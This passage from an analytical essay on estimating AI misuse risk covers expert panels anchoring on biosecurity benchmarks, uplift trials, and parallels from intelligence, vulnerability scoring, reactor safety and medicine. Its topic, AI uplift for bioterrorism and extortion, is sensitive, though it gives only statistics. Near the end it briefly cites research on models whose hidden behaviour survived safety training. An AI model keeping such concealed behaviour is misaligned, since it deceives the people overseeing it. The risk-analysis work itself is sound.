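The test result raised the estimated risk fivefold, and the safeguards cut it to about a third. These figures refer to different capabilities, so the reduction can't be subtracted from the 1.5 per cent. Within the influenza scenario, AI added 0.95 percentage points to the estimated risk, and the safeguards removed 0.85 of those points, or 89 per cent. Experts therefore gave defender response a lot of weight when asked to consider it. The study had no comparable conditions for intent, such as fewer people wanting to cause an epidemic.

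The experts' median risk estimate was slightly higher for the test result than for the influenza scenario. This is surprising, because a troubleshooting test only indicates whether AI could help people make a virus, while the influenza scenario assumes that AI has already helped half of non-experts make one. Giving the test too much weight would produce this pattern. But the small difference could be due to chance, and a higher estimate for the test result could also be justified. A model that matched leading virologists might help people who were already skilled, or help with viruses other than influenza. Reaching that level by early 2026, as the question specified, would also imply that AI was advancing faster than most participants expected.

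Most participants thought no model would match the top virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. An analyst who expected a low score for years and then adjusted only slightly would have underestimated what models could do. The participants' error about the pace of progress was therefore the opposite of the one the critics worry about.

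#### A model with a separate term for intent

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or a very small group will cause an epidemic, accounting for the share of capable people who would try. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make influenza virus from 1 to 11 per cent, and also helped with planning, the number of people capable of an attack would increase elevenfold, but the annual probability of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. This is partly because Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates, many of whom already have the skills, are more likely to attempt an attack than the newly capable graduates.

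Even here, capability affects the estimate of intent. Righetti doubles the share of graduates who would try an attack, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, because more people might try if they knew that AI made success more likely. Righetti also doubles the share for people without a science or engineering degree. A rough calculation from the central values suggests that the risk would rise about fourfold without this assumption, instead of sevenfold. The assumption is plausible, but Righetti supports it with an argument about incentives, not a measurement of how would-be terrorists respond to AI.

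Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1 per cent before the change in capability and 0.6 per cent after it, close to Righetti's result. This agreement is weaker evidence than 11 separate analyses would be, because people reviewing a report may anchor on its figures.

### How forecasters responded to a real result

Hypothetical conditions show how people expect to change their minds, and the Forecasting Research Institute later observed how they did so when a real result arrived. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a laboratory trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The trial found no significant uplift from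 mid-2025 models.

The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of novices to complete all three tasks with only the internet, and 27 per cent with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, or roughly five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Still, models had by then matched leading virologists on the troubleshooting test, but those available that summer gave novices no detectable help with the practical work. An analyst who had treated the test score as a measure of what novices could do in a laboratory would have given it too much weight.

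Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and re-estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to produce a virus by considerably more, so they were not basing their risk estimates on capability alone.

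This could have been sound reasoning, since models in 2028 will be more capable than those in the trial and novices are not the only people who might cause an outbreak. Participants could also have anchored on their own first estimates, which would explain why nearly half made no change. The researchers showed participants both the trial result and each other's forecasts, and described no comparison group that saw neither. Either could therefore have shifted the median and narrowed the range of opinion in the second survey.

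The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median risk estimate was 0.7 per cent. If half succeeded, it was 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.25 per cent that the earlier panel gave for AI enabling half of non-experts to make influenza. The two panels answered somewhat different questions, so the match may be a coincidence. But both figures make the 1.5 per cent for a written test look high, which is the strongest sign in these studies that a benchmark received too much weight.

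### Work on expert panels in 2026

Later researchers have mostly focused on who should make the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that very few people have both deep knowledge of a risk and a good understanding of AI development. It considers simulated experts promising and recommends using them in the same kind of structured process as human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a way to evaluate panels of simulated experts. If such panels become common, analysts will need to know whether the simulated experts also anchor on benchmark scores.

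*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses applying SaferAI's method to biological risk. A cybersecurity panel can compare its estimates with decades of records of vulnerabilities and break-ins, whereas a biological panel has to reason about attacks that have never happened. The paper recommends including experts on biological weapons and biodefence as well as people who can interpret benchmarks. Anchoring may be a greater danger in biology because, without records of past attacks, a test score will be one of the few concrete numbers available.

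### An experiment that could detect the bias

None of these studies appears to have had a control group that made the same estimates without seeing the benchmark information. In SaferAI's studies, the researchers asked experts to base their estimates on the benchmark, so the method was meant to produce estimates that rose with performance. The Forecasting Research Institute did collect unconditional estimates, but from the same people who then gave the conditional ones. Asking people how a test result would change their forecast also suggests to them that it should change.

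Besides a control group, the experiment needs two groups that see exactly the same evidence in different orders. A control group alone would not be enough, because a benchmark score is an informative anchor and ought to change people's estimates.

Suppose researchers randomly divide experts into three groups and ask them to estimate the probability that one of the extortion attacks from earlier sections will succeed. Everyone receives the same information about the criminals, the companies and their defences, and the same written description of what an AI model can do. The first group learns that the model scored 60 per cent on an easy benchmark and gives an estimate. It then learns that the model scored 12 per cent on a harder benchmark and gives a final estimate. The second group sees the scores in the reverse order. The third group sees no scores.

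The first two groups' final estimates should be the same on average, since both groups have seen both scores. If the averages are 32 and 20 per cent, the difference is an error, whatever the true probability is. The anchoring score would be (32 − 20) / (60 − 12), or 25 per cent. The third group would show how much the scores changed people's estimates overall.

Such an experiment would need many more experts than SaferAI recruited. The five final estimates for the hardest exercise in the pilot had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. With that much disagreement, researchers would need about 55 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Three groups would need about 165 people, roughly twice as many as Parry and colleagues surveyed. Fewer would be enough if each person assessed several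 scenarios.

#### Testing the weight given to each factor

People could pass this test and still neglect intent. A second experiment could detect that because the four factors multiply. In the base case, 100 groups cause $50 million of harm a year. Researchers could tell half the participants that AI has doubled only the probability of success, and the other half that only the number of groups has doubled. Either change should raise the estimate to $100 million.

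If the first half of participants answered $100 million on average and the second half $70 million, participants would be giving too little weight to the number of attackers. The researchers could see this without knowing the true risk. They would have to present both changes as equally certain, because otherwise participants could reasonably respond to them differently. They would also have to ask for a single overall judgement, because participants who multiplied out the formula would get the right answer however they felt about the evidence. To find out whether quantification fixation was responsible, they could give some participants the changes in figures and others in words with an agreed meaning.

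Researchers could first run both experiments on simulated experts, thousands of times and at little cost. This would help them choose the wording but could not replace the human participants. In SaferAI's comparison, simulated experts' estimates were closest to people's for probabilities of success and furthest from them for quantities such as the number of attackers, the factor that critics say analysts neglect.

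## Parallels in intelligence, software security, reactor safety and medicine

AI risk analysts have few real outcomes to check their estimates against, but several older fields have more. In each of these fields, people relied on something they could measure to judge something they couldn't, and later events or better data showed how that could go wrong. These cases are well known because the measurement failed, so they can show how such errors happen but not how common they are.

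### Counting weapons to judge intentions

Intelligence agencies are usually better at judging what an enemy can do than what it intends to do, an observation that Reviews in History's *The Image of the Enemy* traces to the historian Ernest May. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said intelligence was "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". He said that from the mid-1960s American intelligence knew roughly how many warheads and combat aircraft the Soviet Union had, and where they were, but knew much less about what Soviet leaders planned to do with them.

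The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) that intelligence agencies use evidence about an adversary's capability to judge its intentions. Armies and missile forces are large, stay at identifiable bases and have to exercise from time to time, so an agency can track them year after year, and its analysts become experts on weapons. When a president asks what the adversary wants, the analysts have no straightforward way to find out, so they apply that expertise.

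Yarhi-Milo tested this argument on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. They covered Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and America's view of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

During Reagan's second term, American intelligence agencies judged the Soviet Union mainly by its missiles, its conventional forces and the economy that paid for them. In their joint National Intelligence Estimates, they gave little weight to the actions of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 he accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required larger cuts from his side. In February 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and later that year he proposed competitive elections with secret ballots.

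By mid-1988 Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had concluded that Soviet aims had changed. US intelligence agencies continued to describe Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical until mid-1989. An estimate they published five days after the Berlin Wall fell still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

The agencies therefore overstated Soviet hostility, and Yarhi-Milo considers their overestimates of Soviet strategic forces and defence spending an important reason for this. Their reasoning was also partly circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces, and then used the forecasts to infer Soviet intentions.

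An AI risk analyst who infers intent from capability can make the same mistake. Suppose the true success rate of extortion attempts is 0.05, but the analyst believes that AI has raised it to 0.10. The analyst then reasons that such a profitable crime must attract twice as many groups. The estimate becomes

200 × 10 × 0.10 × $1 million = $200 million a year,

four times the true figure of $50 million, although the analyst misread only one piece of evidence.

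#### Objections to Yarhi-Milo's account

A weapons build-up can be good evidence of intent. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that a state reveals something about its motives when it pays for a larger army. If he is right, an agency that infers hostility from new missiles may be reasoning soundly. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that his theory and her own both fit what the American agencies did. She prefers her own because political leaders judged the same adversary by other evidence.

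But the leaders had information that the analysts lacked. Reagan and Gorbachev held four summits, with long private conversations, and Shultz came to trust the Soviet foreign minister. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, said that when he briefed the president, he always had to remember that Carter had met the Soviet leader and he himself had not. The difference between leaders and agencies may therefore come partly from the leaders having met their Soviet counterparts, and not only from the agencies' habit of counting weapons.

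The British evidence is even weaker. In the 1930s the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the military chiefs had good reason to concentrate on German weapons. Yarhi-Milo concedes that she therefore cannot definitely conclude how the chiefs would have judged Hitler's long-term aims. Global Policy's *Book Review*, a favourable account of her 2014 book on the same cases, also reports that she does not regard her conclusions as definitive.

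The chiefs' written estimate shows that counting can also err in the other direction. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war came in September 1939. Reasoning from capability could also give the right date. In November 1938 the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939, because he expected the German army to be at its most efficient then.

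Direct evidence about intent can be much less reliable than a count of weapons, so replacing the count with a confident reading of someone's character does not necessarily improve an estimate. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, which Hitler had promised not to do. Reagan's impressions of Gorbachev served him better, but he formed them in much the same way.

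### Severity scores and real attacks

Large organisations have more software vulnerabilities than they can fix at once. To decide which to fix first, many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. The base score depends on technical features, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet and how much of the victim's data it would expose. Scores of 7 and above count as high.

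The computer scientist Luca Allodi argued in his doctoral thesis that this score measures severity, not risk. An organisation that uses it to measure risk assumes that attackers are equally likely to exploit every flaw. In the four-factor formula, that would mean treating the number of attackers and attempts as the same for every flaw, so that only the ease of an attack and its damage vary.

Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, checked this assumption with a method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't, to see whether the two groups differed in some earlier exposure. Allodi and Massacci treated exploitation in a real attack as the disease and a high CVSS score as the exposure.

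The researchers took vulnerabilities from the National Vulnerability Database, the U.S. government's public catalogue. They used attack records from the security company Symantec to identify which ones had been exploited. They also checked whether anyone had published a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates an attack, and whether criminals were selling a working attack on the black market.

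Fixing a vulnerability because it had a high score was no better than choosing one at random. A published proof of concept was a better guide, and a black-market listing was the best. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), an earlier version of the work, compared the benefit of acting on black-market listings to that of wearing a seat belt. The listings were useful because they showed what criminals wanted to buy, which nobody could have learned by examining the software.

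The score's errors were mostly false alarms. Allodi and Massacci describe this using sensitivity and specificity, which doctors use to judge diagnostic tests. Sensitivity is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that a measure flags as dangerous, and specificity is the share of unexploited ones that it does not flag. They found no available measure with high specificity, so a security team could not use any of them to decide which flaws were safe to ignore.

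The false alarms arise partly because a reliable attack takes work to write, and a criminal who already has one that succeeds against many victims has little reason to write another. Allodi (2015) later found that exploitation follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few vulnerabilities account for a very large share of attacks. The average number of attacks per vulnerability is therefore a poor predictor of how often any particular one is attacked.

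The study may understate how well the scores predict attacks, partly because people act on them. Security staff fix high-scoring flaws first, and attackers may avoid a flaw that most of their targets have already fixed. A high score could then lead to fewer attacks by alerting defenders. An AI capability test could look wrong for the same reason if a company responded to an alarming result by strengthening its safeguards, which then prevented the predicted attacks.

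#### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) takes attackers' behaviour into account directly. It estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of computer security incident response teams, publishes new estimates every day. A machine-learning model produces them from features such as the flaw's age, the software's vendor and whether attack code has been published. The model learns how to weight these features from records of past attacks.

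FIRST compared the two systems on 139,473 vulnerabilities, using scores from 1 October 2023. Over the following 30 days, it recorded attacks that exploited 3,852 of them, or 2.8 per cent.

| Rule for deciding what to fix | Vulnerabilities to fix | Exploited ones included | Fixes that addressed an exploited one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

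An organisation that followed the CVSS rule would have had to fix about 80,000 flaws, roughly 77,000 of which were not exploited that month. Under the EPSS rule, it would have had to fix about 3,700, of which 1,300 were not exploited. The CVSS rule had a specificity of about 43 per cent and the EPSS rule about 99 per cent, so exploit prediction supplied much of the specificity that Allodi and Massacci found missing. These figures describe an older version of the model, as FIRST released a new one in March 2025.

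On these data, CVSS did better than chance. Fixing a random 57 per cent of the flaws would have caught 57 per cent of the exploited ones, while the CVSS rule caught 82 per cent. Allodi and Massacci may have found no advantage because they compared vulnerabilities with similar characteristics, which removes some of the differences that a score reflects. Severity scores may contain some information about attackers' choices, but far less than a system built from records of those choices.

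At this threshold, exploit prediction still missed more than a third of the exploited flaws. It learns only from attacks that somebody detected, so a spy who quietly uses a flaw against one embassy may leave no trace in the data. Measuring attackers' behaviour can therefore create another streetlight effect, in which the attacks defenders learn to predict are the common, noisy ones. The system also covers only vulnerabilities already listed in the public catalogue. It estimates the chance of an attack somewhere in the world, not the chance of an attack on a particular company or the damage an attack would do.

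Its predictions also depend on the future resembling the past. If attackers have ignored most flaws because writing attacks took a lot of work, AI models that reduce that work could make many more flaws worth exploiting. A prediction model trained on data from earlier years would then underestimate the risk until it had learned from enough new attacks. Daily updates shorten this delay but cannot remove it.

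Even so, exploit prediction shows that analysts can measure part of what attackers intend. It uses attackers' past behavior to predict which methods they will choose, and anyone with the attack data can check the prediction within a month.

### The missing branches of a fault tree

Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare breakdown by drawing a fault tree. The breakdown goes at the top, with its possible causes below it and their own causes below them. If the engineers know how often the smallest parts fail, they can combine these figures into a probability of the breakdown. That probability doesn't include the risk from any cause they leave off the tree.

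Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice such gaps. They used a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with seven main branches that included the battery, the fuel system, the ignition, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 such failures would belong under each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three branches missing.

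Anyone who noticed that the ignition was missing from the tree should have counted ignition failures under "all other problems". Non-mechanics who saw the full tree assigned about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". Going by their figures, non-mechanics who saw the incomplete tree should have assigned it about 47 per cent, but they assigned 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics did better, though their figure was still only about half what it should have been.

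Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Adding detail to the tree otherwise made little difference.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three of the proposed explanations for why people overlook branches missing from a fault tree. People may not think of causes they haven't been shown. They may be unsure what "all other problems" covers, and so count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

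All of these could affect readers of an AI risk assessment. In the extortion example, the probability of success has three steps, each of which a laboratory could test with several benchmarks, while the number of criminal groups is a single figure. An assessment with a chapter on every step and a paragraph on the groups might make capability seem more important simply because it is split into more parts. If the assessment omitted the groups altogether, many readers might not notice. The omission would also be harder to challenge than a benchmark score that analysts had wrongly anchored on, because there would be no number to dispute.

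#### Human error in the Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first attempt to calculate the risk from a whole nuclear power plant using probabilistic methods. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that an American reactor would have a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years of operation. The team had reasonable records of how often pumps, valves and electrical parts failed, though few came from nuclear plants.

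The team estimated how often staff would make some errors, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position after maintenance or failing to carry out a required step in time. An analyst can treat these lapses in a known procedure much like a faulty valve. Listing everything that operators might do if they misunderstand an emergency is far harder. The team largely left out such mistakes, in which operators make matters worse while trying to help.

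The Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The team had found no way to quantify how well operators would adapt during an accident, which tended to make the estimates too high. Doubts about whether the trees were complete, and about single events that could disable several safety systems at once, suggested that the estimates were too low. Leaving out human behaviour thus made the range of estimates too narrow.

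In March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators believed the system contained too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. By then, American commercial reactors had operated for only a few hundred reactor-years, over which the study's central estimate implied at most a few per cent chance of a meltdown. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, but this one showed that a human response the engineers had barely modelled could determine the outcome.

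AI evaluators who test attacks on an undefended network likewise leave out defenders' mistakes as well as their skill. A confused security team might shut down the wrong machine or restore a backup that the intruder has already altered.

### Drugs that improved a marker and increased deaths

After a heart attack, some patients have premature heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) explain in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for death, and that doctors often treated them with drugs that suppress irregular rhythms. Because the drugs removed the premature beats, it seemed that they should also save lives.

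Doctors could easily count irregular heartbeats with a portable heart monitor, but they often had not measured whether patients who took drugs to suppress them lived longer. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial set out to measure this in 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a record of the trial's design, all the patients first took a drug openly to see whether it worked on their heartbeats. The researchers then left out those who did not respond and randomly assigned the rest to an active drug or a placebo.

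NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). This is roughly one additional death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, describe an early finding that deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as common in the groups taking the drugs. They found this especially surprising because the patients had been at only moderate risk of such deaths.

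The trial continued as CAST-II with a third drug, moricizine. Its organisers tried to recruit patients who were more likely to have serious rhythm problems, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). They stopped CAST-II early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

In this case the measurement was misleading about the direction of the drugs' effect, not just its size. Without the placebo group, the error could have lasted much longer. A doctor who prescribed flecainide saw the premature beats disappear. If the patient later died, it would have looked like one more death from heart disease, since everyone in treatment had already had a heart attack. The harm became visible only when researchers compared hundreds of similar people who did and didn't take the drugs.

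#### What validating a surrogate marker requires

A surrogate marker is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. Premature heartbeats were a surrogate for death and did predict it. But a surrogate also has to show how a treatment will affect the outcome, and a marker can predict an outcome well without showing that.

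The statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict standard in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Let Z be the treatment, S the marker and T the outcome. The central condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know a patient's marker, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help us predict the outcome any better. This holds only if the marker captures the treatment's entire effect on the outcome.

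The heart drugs did not meet this condition. Patients on them had fewer premature beats but more deaths, so the drugs must also have affected survival in a way that the number of beats did not capture. Most likely, they sometimes caused fatal rhythms themselves.

Suppressing the beats might even have helped patients. Suppose that suppression alone would have lowered the death rate from 3.5 per cent to 2.5 per cent (an invented figure). The drugs' other effects would then have added 5.8 percentage points to reach the 8.3 per cent that the trial found. Evidence that a marker causes the outcome therefore doesn't show that a treatment which improves the marker will help patients, because the treatment can do more harm by another route.

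A single trial can rule out a surrogate marker, but supporting a marker takes several trials. Researchers compare trials that measured both the marker and the final outcome to check whether the treatments that changed the marker most also changed the outcome most. If so, the marker may be a good guide to the effect of a new treatment that works in a similar way. Lower blood pressure has passed this kind of test for many drugs that prevent strokes.

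A treatment that works in a different way needs new evidence. The drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, which should have protected the heart. Pfizer stopped a large trial of it in 2006 because more patients were dying with the drug than without it.

A benchmark score is a surrogate for harm when an analyst uses it to estimate what harm a new model will do. To validate it, researchers would need several models for which they knew both the change in the score and the resulting change in attackers' success. They have very few such pairs. In biology, the virology test and the laboratory trial with 153 novices provide one, but researchers cannot tell from a single pair how scores and success generally move together, and laboratory success is itself a surrogate for an epidemic.

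The closest parallel to the heart drugs is a company training a model to do worse on a hacking benchmark, on the assumption that this will reduce harm. In an invented example, the unrestricted model would raise the success rate of extortion attempts from 5 to 10 per cent, and the training would bring it down to 6 per cent if nobody else reacted. But if companies had also been using the model to repair their software and now could not, the success rate might rise to 11 per cent. Expected harm would then be $110 million a year, compared with $100 million without the training, even though the benchmark score had fallen. The training could just as well reduce harm as the company hoped, and the score would fall in the same way in both cases.

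### How closely AI misuse resembles these cases

The comparison depends on whether someone can react to the measurement and whether analysts can find out what happened afterwards.

| Field | Does an adversary adapt? | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|
| Military intelligence | Yes, by bluffing, hiding forces or changing plans | A few cases, often clear only decades later |
| Software security | Yes, by switching to other flaws | Thousands of exploited vulnerabilities, but only from detected attacks |
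| Reactor safety | Not in an accident, though operators adapt | Many failures of parts, very few meltdowns |
| Medicine | No | Deaths counted in randomised trials |
| AI misuse | Yes, by changing models, methods or targets | Some cyberattacks and frauds, with AI's contribution often unclear; no known AI-enabled epidemic |

Software security is the closest match for AI-assisted hacking because its adversaries adapt and analysts have enough attacks to learn from. The comparison does not extend to risks without such records. EPSS could draw on data from thousands of exploited vulnerabilities, while analysts of biological attacks have almost no cases. Exploit prediction also ranks flaws against one another, whereas a company deciding whether to release a model may need to know how much harm to expect, which even a perfect ranking would not show. And a single new model can change how difficult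 every flaw is to exploit, so past attacks are a less reliable guide to its effects than to which existing flaw criminals will use next month.

In both military intelligence and AI misuse, clear outcomes are lacking and it is tempting to infer intent from capability. But that inference is weaker for AI than it was for the Soviet Union. A government that builds missiles has chosen to spend money on them, so the missiles are some evidence of what it wants. An AI model's hacking skills reflect the choices of its developer, not of the criminals who use it. A high benchmark score could indicate what an attack would cost those criminals, and perhaps that more of them would find it worthwhile, but it isn't evidence of hostile plans in the way an arms build-up might be.

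Extortion groups also don't show their intentions through public acts such as signing treaties or withdrawing armies. An analyst has to judge hundreds of groups, most of them unknown, from small signs such as what they buy or whom they recruit. But a large population of criminals may be easier to predict in aggregate than a single leader such as Gorbachev, whose behavior nobody could have calculated from past cases.

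Leaving one possibility out of a risk estimate can matter far more for AI misuse than for reactors, because attackers search for weak points. Engineers who leave out one way for a reactor to fail underestimate the total risk by roughly the probability of that failure. But if analysts leave out one way to attack a company, criminals who find the other routes blocked may all switch to it. Reactor analysts also had failure rates for individual parts that were fairly stable from year to year, while an attack's success rate can change within days of a new model or software update.

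Medicine provides the strongest evidence that a trusted measurement can mislead, but its method, the randomised trial, is also the hardest to copy. Nobody can release a model in 50 randomly chosen countries and withhold it from 50 others, because people would share it across borders and defenders in one country would learn from attacks in another. Researchers can run randomised trials on smaller questions, as they do in uplift studies, and could also test whether AI helps security teams stop more intruders. Such trials could not measure how many people will want to attack once the model is available, because the researchers decide who takes part and what they attempt.

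## Are estimates of intent unfalsifiable?

Since no trial can show how many people will want to attack once a model is available, some analysts would leave intent out of risk estimates altogether. They consider estimates of it unfalsifiable, meaning compatible with every possible observation, so that nothing could count against them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can observe what a threat actor wants.
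2. An analyst can therefore adjust an estimate of intent to fit whatever happens.
3. An estimate that fits whatever happens should not affect a decision.
4. Risk assessments should therefore rest on capability, which evaluators can test.

If the argument is sound, analysts who give capability most of the weight are following good scientific practice by refusing to guess at intent, and critics are wrong to call this a streetlight effect.

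### Intentions between states

Scholars of international politics have defended the first step most thoroughly. Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), so the question remains in dispute.

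Even if Rosato is right, an unreliable estimate can still be falsifiable. We can learn that a way of judging intentions is unreliable only by comparing its results with what states later did. Chamberlain's trust in Hitler's word at Munich was a falsifiable estimate of intent, because the occupation of Czechoslovakia six months later showed that it was wrong.

People who distrust estimates of intent often also claim that intent changes faster than capability. Mearsheimer (2025), in *War and International Politics*, points out that the United States was allied with China against Japan in 1945, and that within five years the relationships had reversed. If an ally can become an enemy in less time than it takes to build a navy, a government should prepare for what its neighbours could do. But this example works only because observers could tell that the relationships had changed. It also applies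 poorly to AI misuse, where capability can change very quickly. A criminal group may have been in the same business for years, but it can start using a new model on the day of its release.

The other claim is that underestimating an enemy is worse than overestimating one. Suppose a company can buy a $30 million safeguard that would prevent an attack that does $300 million of damage. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of the attack is above 10 per cent. If the attack would do $3 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Higher stakes justify acting on a smaller probability, but the company still has to judge whether the probability is above 1 per cent, which depends partly on whether anyone wants to carry out the attack.

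Overestimates can also be harmful. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Rosato argues that great powers strengthen their forces because they cannot be confident of each other's peaceful intentions, and that this can set off arms races, crises and possibly wars.

### Capabilities-based planning

The argument seems to have a precedent in American defence policy. The US Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* of 2001 adopted a "capabilities-based" approach on the grounds that the United States could not know with confidence who would threaten it decades later, but could anticipate the capabilities an adversary might use. An official quoted before the review in DVIDS's *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says* called lists of potential enemies immaterial.

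Paul Davis, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked out how the department could put the approach into practice. His 2002 monograph, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, defines the approach as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices.

He criticized planning around one or two detailed scenarios. He explains that this worked reasonably well during the Cold War because the Soviet threat was so large and varied that forces designed to meet it could do many other things. In the 1990s the department replaced the Soviet threat with two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and assumed that both enemies would be stronger than seemed likely. Planners came to treat these illustrations as the wars they would fight.

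Davis would instead begin with a long list of plausible scenarios, from a North Korean invasion of the South to an attack on drug lords in Latin America. Planners would use the list to identify a few difficult missions, such as stopping an invading army quickly, and then compare ways of carrying them out in varied circumstances.

Davis gives little support to the argument against estimating intent. He calls the usual contrast between capabilities-based planning and "threat-based planning" a "red herring", because capabilities-based planning is also very much concerned with threats. He writes that nobody seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year to insure against the abstract possibility that some threat might arise somewhere. A planner who decides which scenarios are plausible has already made a rough judgement about who might want to do what. Davis objects to relying on a single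 such judgement, and an AI company could follow his advice by planning for several kinds of attacker.

The word "capability" is also misleading here, because Davis is mostly concerned with what American forces should be able to do, whereas a hacking benchmark measures a tool that an attacker might use. The closest equivalent in AI would be a company asking whether its safeguards and its customers' defences could cope with many different attacks.

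Defence writers disagree about how the approach turned out. *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (USNI News, 2015) argues that the 2001 review abandoned the hard work of identifying adversaries in advance, which gave it a "false clarity" and narrowed American strategy. *Threats or Capabilities?*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recommends a mixture of threat-based and capability-based planning. It notes that planners who concentrated on particular threats failed to foresee the Gulf War, Kosovo and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

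### From people's intent to a model's intent

A 2026 forum essay on benchmarks and threat models applies the argument to AI. It urges governments to treat rising benchmark scores as strategic warnings, especially those on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can solve complex software problems without human direction. The essay acknowledges that threat assessment traditionally weighs both capability and intent, but argues that this fails for AI because a system's intent is ambiguous and depends on context. As evidence, it cites research in which models' hidden behaviour persisted through safety training.

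The essay has moved from the intent of people to the intent of a model, which is closer to propensity. Hidden behaviour in a model is a good reason to be cautious about tests of what that model tends to do, but it is no reason to think that police cannot estimate how many gangs extort money from small companies. It also doesn't show that propensity cannot be tested, since the researchers tested for the behaviour and found that it had survived.

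The essay's main historical example also weakens its case. It attributes the surprise at Pearl Harbor to a failure to combine the available signals, including diplomatic communications and Japanese fleet movements. Much of their value lay in what they could reveal about Japan's plans.

### Traces of intent

Nobody can observe an extortionist's intent directly, but someone who intends to commit a crime usually has to take steps toward it. Groups recruit members, buy tools, make attempts and talk to one another. The forecasts in this table are invented, but investigators or companies could check all of them.

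| Trace | Forecast | Other reasons it could come true |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Adverts on one criminal forum for people who can run AI models will double within six months | Police or swindlers are posting false adverts |
| Purchases | At least three groups will buy a particular AI attack tool by June | Security researchers are buying it under false names |
| Attempts | At least 20 companies in one country will report extortion attempts next quarter | The government has tightened its reporting rules |
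| Communications | A developer will block more than 50 accounts for seeking help with extortion | The developer has improved its monitoring |

These traces are only indirect evidence of intent, and attackers can hide or fake them. But evaluators also have to infer capability from a model's answers to a limited number of tasks, and the inference can fail if the tasks are unrepresentative. Exploit prediction already uses traces of behaviour in this way to forecast which software flaws criminals will attack.

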